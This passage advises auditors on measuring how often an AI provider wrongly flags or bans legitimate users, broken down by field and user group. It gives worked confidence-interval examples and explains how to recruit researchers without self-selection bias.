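The auditor should ask for each measure broken down by field, such as computer security, biology and ordinary programming. They should also ask for it by user group, such as verified institutions, independent researchers, new companies and people writing in different languages. Some combinations of field and group matter most, because a provider could treat both biologists and independent researchers well on average but still flag a large share of independent biologists.

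Samples for such small groups are usually too small to give reliable figures. If three of 20 reviewed bans on independent biologists were wrong, the estimate is 15%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The auditor can combine several periods or review every ban in the group. If a provider publishes the 15% without the range, readers may mistake a change to 5% or 25% in the next figure for a trend.

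An auditor can also start from people instead of alerts. They could recruit 300 researchers, check that their work is legitimate, and ask the provider how often it flagged, restricted or banned each of them in the past year. If this had happened to 30 of them, the rate would be 10%, with a confidence interval of roughly 7 to 13%. People who have had trouble with a provider are more likely to volunteer, so the auditor should recruit from membership lists or conference programmes and not mention bans in the invitation.
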